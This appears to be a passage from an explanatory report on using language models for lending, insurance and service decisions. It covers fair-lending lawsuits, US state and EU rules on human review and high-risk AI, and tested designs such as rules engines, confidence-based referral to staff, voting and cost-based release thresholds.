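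It is also unclear how the law treats a model that reacts to names. Suppose a model refuses Lakisha Robinson and approves Emily Baker on otherwise identical files. This looks like disparate treatment, which is still illegal. But a name is not itself a protected characteristic, and the lender could argue that no one at the company intended the model to use it as a proxy for race. Robinson could reply that the lender's own system treated her differently because of race. Lenders would be unwise to rely on the argument about intent, especially after an audit has shown them that the model treats such applicants differently.

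### Court challenges and the laws that still apply

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs began the first in Washington, D.C., in May with their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The Alliance warned in a separate statement that the rule makes harmful lending algorithms more likely. Two of the other plaintiffs are private companies, one that analyses data for banks and one that develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

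The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, and that the bureau allowed too little time for comments and did not properly answer many of them. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it has applied to lenders since July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. It says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

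The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A refused applicant can also sue a lender directly under ECOA and argue that the act still covers disparate impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges do not have to defer to the bureau's interpretation.

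Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but this would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the remaining protection comes mostly from the states. NCLC highlights California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York for their strong laws. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders on the day the bureau published its rule to remind them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there.

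A national lender still has reason to compare approval rates across groups, but a borrower in a state with weaker law may have little protection if the lender uses a different model or policy there. At the federal level, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use statistical tests of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

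Outsiders will have less data for finding problems in small-business lending. In a separate rule of May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped plans to collect data on loan prices and reasons for refusal (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

EU law still recognises the equivalent of disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination. A practice that puts people of one race or sex at a particular disadvantage in access to goods and services is unlawful unless the company has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A European lender would have to justify the heavy weight on occupation even if nobody intended to disadvantage anyone.

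US insurers are subject mainly to state laws. These generally let insurers charge different prices for different risks but prohibit unfair discrimination between people with similar risks. A 2021 Colorado law also requires insurers to guard against unfair discrimination resulting from outside consumer data and the algorithms that use it.

### Letting a person review the decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, when a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the customer can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. European data protection authorities expect a meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

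In the US, the most specific rules on human review concern health insurance. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software cannot base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

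That last requirement addresses the way tools like UnitedHealth's nH Predict compare a patient with earlier ones. A language model that reads the patient's own records could comply more easily. It could still break the rule in practice if it overlooked the one entry that made the patient unusual and relied on what is typical for the diagnosis.

Other states have similar rules. Texas prohibits companies that review medical care from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, but lets them use algorithms for administrative work and fraud detection. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and exercise independent judgment. This would rule out signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

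These laws rely on the clinician to catch the model's errors, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that this will happen. The laws would protect patients better if insurers also had to show how often reviewers reject bad recommendations. That would help a regulator tell whether reviewers are using their own judgment or just signing off on the model's recommendations.

State insurance laws also leave out many patients. Large US employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law largely exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance regulation, and it overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity. The insurer may use an algorithm to assist, but it must base its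 decision on the patient's individual circumstances.

Colorado is extending human review beyond health care. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about lending and insurance, and to assess the impact of their systems. The state replaced that law before it took effect with SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027. The new law focuses more on telling people about automated decisions, offering human review after an adverse outcome and keeping records.

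The new approach helps people who know that something went wrong and are willing to contest it, but it does less about errors that nobody notices. If a model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants and 20 ask for a review, even perfect reviewers would correct only 20 decisions unless the company also checked the other 980 files for the same error.

### Keeping records and testing the system

The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by the end of 2025. Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written programme for AI systems that affect customers, including those used for claims. The programme should name the people responsible, describe how the insurer tests for errors, unfair discrimination and changes over time, and cover systems from outside suppliers. The programme should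 be stricter where a mistake could do customers more harm.

A bulletin of this kind explains how a state's regulator will apply existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices, and what documents the regulator may request in an examination. It does not create new law. An insurer that followed every recommendation could still break the law by wrongly denying claims.

In 2026 the NAIC began testing a standard questionnaire in about a dozen states for examiners to use when asking insurers about these systems. It covers how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risk and what data they rely on. The questionnaire should help regulators find out where insurers use language models. But its value will depend on whether insurers supply test results, because a company can describe good governance without knowing how often its model is wrong.

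Language models make it harder for an insurer to keep the records it needs to reconstruct a denial, especially if the supplier has since changed or retired the model. The NAIC's bulletin encourages insurers to seek contract terms that give them audit rights and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators, but a small insurer has little bargaining power with a leading AI developer.

There is less agreement about what federal bank supervisors should require. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) discusses new guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The advocacy group Better Markets says the guidance ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. A bank could therefore document its model carefully and still not examine which applicants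 it refuses.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed requirements for records and testing, but only for uses on a list of high-risk systems. The list includes some of the decisions that lenders and insurers make:

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
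| Setting prices for motor or home insurance | No |
| Deciding claims under private insurance | No |
| Ordinary customer service | No |

Claims handling and customer service are therefore not on the list, at least when a private company does the work. The act separately lists systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and services, including health care, so a claim to a public health insurer may be covered. Credit for companies is also not on the list, which refers only to individuals.

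The high-risk list somewhat arbitrarily includes a model that raises the price of a health policy by €20 a month but not one that rejects a €50,000 hospital claim under the same policy. Other rules still apply to the rejection, including the insurance contract, national insurance law and, if nobody reviewed it, Article 22 of the GDPR. EIOPA also issued an opinion in August 2025 on how insurers should govern AI systems that are not high-risk.

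A system used for a listed purpose does not count as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data, and poses no significant risk to people. A model that copies income figures from payslips might qualify for this exception. However, the exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their financial situation, so a model that summarises an applicant's reliability would almost certainly not qualify.

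EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The provider of a high-risk system will have to manage the system's risks, check its training and test data for bias, prepare technical documentation and make the system log events automatically. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cope with errors, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The company that uses the system will have to keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

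A general-purpose language model has no single accuracy figure that a lender could copy into these documents, because its accuracy depends partly on the prompt. The lender would have to test the complete system, including the prompt, and retest it after changing any part.

Responsibility can also move from the developer to the lender. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A bank that prompted a general chatbot to score loan applicants could therefore become the provider and have to document a system whose training data it has never seen.

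The act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on them too much), and override or stop them. Awareness may not help much, since training in AI did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani experiment from wrong advice. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output will also be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

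The main legal duty of companies that use chatbots for customer service is to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Disclosure helps customers decide how far to trust an answer but does not make the answer correct. If the chatbot misstates a policy, the customer usually has to rely on ordinary contract, consumer or negligence law, as Moffatt did against Air Canada.

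### Whether federal law will override the states

Much of the US protection described here comes from the states, and the federal government has opposed some of it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

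An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, Colorado's new law and California's rules for health insurers might be at risk. New York's ban on lending discrimination would be less exposed because it applies to decisions made by people, scorecards and language models alike.

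## Which system designs make the decisions more reliable?

In the tests published so far, the clearest gains come from using a language model to extract the facts and fixed rules to make the decision, and from sending uncertain cases to staff. Taking a vote among several answers or using a model to check the answer helps less consistently. All these designs can miss an error when the model misreads a fact but appears certain, so a company also has to test the complete system.

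### Letting the model read and fixed rules decide

In this design, a language model answers narrow questions about a file, and ordinary code applies rules to the answers to make the decision. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking documents against an organisation's policies, turns each policy condition into a question that the model can answer from the document. In lending, a fitted classifier would replace the rules. The random forest tested on Taiwanese card data ranked borrowers slightly better alone than when a language model made the final judgement.

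Take the CNY 24,000 medical claim from *InsClaimBench*. The model would answer questions such as whether the event fell in the waiting period and whether it was an accident. Code would then check the event and causation module with this formula:

*covered event* AND *expenses related, reasonable and necessary* AND (*outside waiting period* OR *accident* OR *waiting period waived*)

The module passes because the event was an accident. The code then checks the other two modules, makes the deductions and pays CNY 7,000. It applies the formula correctly every time, but it cannot tell whether the model read the file correctly:

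| What the model extracts | Payout (CNY) |
|---|---|
| Every fact correctly | 7,000 |
| An illness instead of an accident | 0 |
| Other compensation of 1,000 instead of 10,000 | 16,000 |

Both errors produce a wrong payout from a correct calculation, but the insurer can trace each one to a single recorded fact and compare that fact with the file. Inputs that require judgment, such as whether an expense was "reasonable", are harder to check, and in this design the language model still makes those judgments.

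When GPT-5.6 Sol judged every rule correctly but still made the wrong payout decision, a rules engine would have corrected the decision. However, the model misjudged whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion in 44% of the relevant property claims, and a rules engine would have applied those wrong judgments.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared the two approaches on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public test of legal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided 91.8% of the cases correctly by itself. When it only extracted the facts and a rules engine decided, 94.8% of the decisions were correct. The researchers work at Aethis, which builds the engine. They chose three of the nine tasks because these required combining several conditions, and those three accounted for 21 of the 29 extra correct answers. On the other six tasks, which were chosen at random, the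 gain was only eight cases out of 850. Fixed rules therefore seem most useful for policies with many interacting conditions.

Someone also has to write the rules. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested GPT-5 on 100 invented US tax cases and counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

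| What GPT-5 does | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translates the law and the facts into code | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translates only the facts, for use with hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The hand-written rules, together with five similar solved cases as examples, cut wrong answers from 24 to nine. When GPT-5 had to write the rules too, its code often failed to run, but at least those failures were visible. The researchers used tax provisions edited to remove ambiguity, whereas insurance policies contain plenty of it. Experts would have to settle each ambiguity before coding the rule and update the code whenever the policy changed. Simpson and colleagues likewise note that their engine guarantees only that the code applies the rules as written, so the rules may still not match the policy.

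### Sending uncertain cases to staff

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the insurer has enough staff to decide the 200 claims on which the model is least confident. This removes all the model's errors if it is always less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. But if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, about 160 errors remain among the 800 claims it decides automatically, which is the same 20% error rate as without review.

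Researchers call this selective prediction. The insurer needs to choose a confidence cut-off, but it can't just pick 95%, because stated confidence may not match accuracy. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), such a procedure works with any measure of uncertainty.

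The insurer first sets a maximum error rate, say 5%, and has the model decide a sample of past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. In the version used by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, it starts with a strict cut-off and gradually loosens it. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample, and it stops when that limit exceeds the target. For example:

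| Confidence cut-off | Claims above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 350 | 14 | 4.0% | 5.7% |

The insurer would keep the 95% cut-off, even though the observed error rate at 90% was also below the target.

No cut-off can avoid a certain minimum of referrals. If a model's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, Kotte shows that it must refer at least

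(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of its cases. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time and a 5% target, this is 15.8%, or 158 of 1,000 claims. Even that assumes all 158 are errors, which leaves 42 errors among the other 842. An insurer can do this calculation before paying for anything more elaborate.

The guarantee holds only if future claims resemble the sample. Kotte set cut-offs for small and mid-sized open models on one dataset and applied them to another on which the models' error rate was above the target. The models missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in helped when conditions changed gradually, but not in these abrupt switches between datasets. A storm, a new product or a model update could also cause an insurer's cut-off to miss its target.

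A guarantee on the average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 75% of an insurer's automatic decisions are about motor claims and 25% are about medical claims, and the model gets 2% of the motor decisions and 14% of the medical decisions wrong. The overall error rate is 5%. If medical claims grow to half the total, it rises to 8%, even though the error rate for each type is unchanged.

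Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that the standard method for deciding when a model should decline to answer broke its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. Setting a separate cut-off for each group eliminated the violations for two small models on a set of science questions. But the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, and on a harder test one of them declined every question. An insurer that wants the same protection for small groups of customers should expect to keep many more staff to handle the cases the model declines.

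### Repeated runs, votes and checking models

A company can also run the model several times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three runs is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Over 1,000 decisions, this would cut errors from 200 to 104, with three times as many model calls.

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose the model misreads a clause that affects 150 of 1,000 claims and gets those claims wrong on every run. It gets another 250 wrong one time in five, which adds about 50 errors per run, and it always gets the other 600 right. A majority vote over three runs reduces the 50 errors to about 26 but leaves the 150 unchanged, so about 176 of the roughly 200 errors remain.

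In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on an invented law for certifying spacecraft crews. The model wrongly rejected applicants in seven of the 68 scenarios. The researchers ran each of those seven scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 runs.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In another of the researchers' tests, a contractor had damaged sound property to reach a defective part on a £200 million project. The policy covered this kind of damage on large projects, but only for claims that met an earlier condition, which this claim did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 at its default setting all approved the claim. Only GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning refused it, so a vote among the four would have approved it by three to one. This is one scenario from a test designed to be difficult, so it shows that models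 can share an error but not how often they do.

Comparing runs is more useful for deciding when the system should abstain. When Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-5 calculate each tax bill twice and accepted only matching answers, wrong answers fell from 24 to nine, while right answers fell only from 76 to 73. The other 18 cases would go to a professional. Both runs had reached the same wrong amount in the nine remaining errors.

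A second model that checks the first has a mixed record. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained small Qwen3 models to judge each action of a service agent before it took effect. Adding the checker to the 8-billion-parameter agent changed pass^4 (success in all four attempts) as follows:

| Service area | Agent alone (%) | Agent with checker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 11.1 | 27.8 |
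| Airline | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Retail | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Telehealth | 30.0 | 25.0 |

The telecoms test had only 18 tasks and the telehealth test only 20, so the telehealth difference amounts to one or two tasks. Even so, the checker made no clear improvement in retail, the only area it was trained on. A checker can block correct actions as well as wrong ones, so a company should measure how often it does each before adopting it.

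### Extra checks for hard service requests

Checking every message slows down customers who only want a simple return. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, July 2026) therefore tests a system that checks selectively. After each customer message, a router (the same language model with a short prompt) labels the conversation simple or complex. In complex conversations, the agent can ask about conflicting instructions, and it must reconsider every change to the company's records before making it, for example by checking whether the change would block something else the customer wants.

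In one airline task, a customer wanted to remove a checked bag, which the policy forbade, and switch to a nonstop flight, which it allowed. The ordinary agent explained the baggage rule but did not change the flight. The agent with extra checks separated the two requests and changed the flight.

The researchers ran each τ²-bench task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. They had already identified 61 of the 114 retail tasks as hard because the requests involved conflicting or interdependent steps. Subtracting these from the totals gives the results for the other 53:

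| Agent model (simulated customer) | Hard tasks passed, before → after | Other tasks passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 3.5) | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

The system passed more of the hard tasks in all three set-ups. On the full set, however, ChatGPT 5.5 passed 89 tasks with the system, down from 96. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine requests dilute the benefit, but dilution can't turn a gain into a loss. They report that the router sent none of the other 53 tasks to the extra checks, so results on those tasks should have stayed about the same. Instead, the model passed 12 fewer of them. If chance caused that drop, it could also have produced the gains of four to eight hard tasks. Otherwise, the new system affected routine requests in some way the researchers did not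 intend.

The airline results are more favourable. The number of tasks passed rose from 34 to 39 of 50 with Gemini 3.5, and from 37 to 42 with ChatGPT 5.5.

In eight retail tasks that failed without the extra checks and succeeded with them, the checks raised the average conversation time from 36 to 74 seconds and the agent's tool calls from 4.6 to 9.5. Customers sent only slightly more messages, 7.0 instead of 6.3. The added time is a small drawback if the checks really do prevent wrong refunds. But the customers were simulated, so the study can't show whether real ones would mind the wait.

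### Testing before and after release

A company can find many of these failures before customers do by testing the complete system, including its prompt, rules and cut-offs. It should run each test case several times and include pairs of cases that differ in one fact, as *InsClaimBench* does. Some of these changes should reverse the decision, while others, such as a new phone number for the hospital, should not affect it. This is a harder test than checking a single version of each case, because the system must handle both kinds of change correctly in every run.

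The test set has to be large enough to show how often the system makes the error that matters most. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly denies fewer than 1% of valid claims, an insurer needs to test it on 299 valid claims without a single wrongful denial. If the system wrongly denies one claim, the insurer needs a total of 473.

The company must repeat the test after every change, including changes it did not make. Simpson and colleagues repeated their tests in April 2026, six weeks after the first round, with the same prompts and model names. Claude Opus 4.6's score on the 68 spacecraft scenarios rose from 61 to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 62 to 60. They could not retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

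Prompt changes also need to be tested on cases the model already gets right. When the researchers told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but its wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. A company that retested only the seven known failures would have recorded an improvement.

After release, the company can have staff decide a random sample of automated cases again without seeing the model's answer, which could influence them. The sample should include approvals and confident decisions, since nobody else reviews those. Kotte tested a statistical monitor that correctly withheld approval in all 16 transfers described above, but it required the correct answer to every case.

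### Setting a release threshold from the cost of errors

A single accuracy target, such as 95%, treats all errors as equal. A company can instead give each type of error a cost and compare the total with that of its present process. Suppose a wrongful denial costs $2,000, including the customer's loss, a wrongful payment costs $500, and each claim that staff handle costs $20. Per 1,000 claims, the results might be:

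| | Present process | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrongful payments | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Claims handled by staff | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Total cost | $50,000 | $34,000 | $47,000 |

System A makes the most errors, 45, but costs the least. System B also costs less than the present process, but it doubles wrongful denials. The insurer therefore needs a second condition, such as allowing no more wrongful denials than its staff make now. It should apply both conditions to the upper limits of its test results, not just to the observed figures.

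Jurayj and colleagues show how much the size of errors can matter. They charged each system the full amount of any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for every case it left unanswered, the average cost of filing a US tax return. With hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same record:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
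| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

Excluding unanswered cases, GPT-4.1's eight errors cost about $23,400 in total and GPT-5's nine cost about $230. With so few errors, averages based on them are very uncertain, and one or two large mistakes could explain most of the gap.

Requiring two matching answers from GPT-5 reduced its errors from nine to six but raised the average cost to $29.28. The requirement left five more cases unanswered, and the errors it removed had cost nothing under this formula.

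Leaving some costs out of the calculation can also hide harm. The tax formula assigns no cost to small underpayments. An insurer that counted only its own money would record a wrongful denial as a saving unless the customer appealed, which few do. Unless the calculation includes the customer's loss, the threshold will favour systems that deny too many claims.

### Whether stronger models make this unnecessary

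Some people argue that companies should wait for better models instead of spending time building rules engines and extra checks, because a newer model may soon solve the problem these address. Substantial evidence supports this view. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 missed two of Simpson and colleagues' 58 construction insurance scenarios. By April, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models got all 58 right, along with 16 new ones, so Aethis's own test no longer showed a difference between its engine and the best models.

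The routing study also supports this view. With the same simulated customer, replacing Gemini 3.5 with ChatGPT 5.5 raised the number of retail tasks passed from 67 to 96, while adding the extra checks to Gemini 3.5 raised it only to 74. A company choosing between the two would have done better to choose the better model than this particular set of checks.

In other tests, hand-written rules and extra checks still helped strong models. GPT-5 alone calculated 76 tax bills correctly, compared with 56 for the older o3, and adding hand-written rules cut GPT-5's errors by more than half. ChatGPT 5.5 passed more airline tasks with the extra checks than without them. None of these tests included the strongest models of December 2026, which may gain less.

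A rules engine also has advantages that higher accuracy doesn't replace. It will return the same decision on the same facts next year, and the company can show which rule produced it. A model that scores 100% on 74 scenarios could still be wrong about 4% of the time on similar claims, and its supplier may change it without notice. An insurer that thinks its model could replace the rules engine can run both on the same claims for a few months and have experts review every claim on which they disagree and a sample of those on which they agree.
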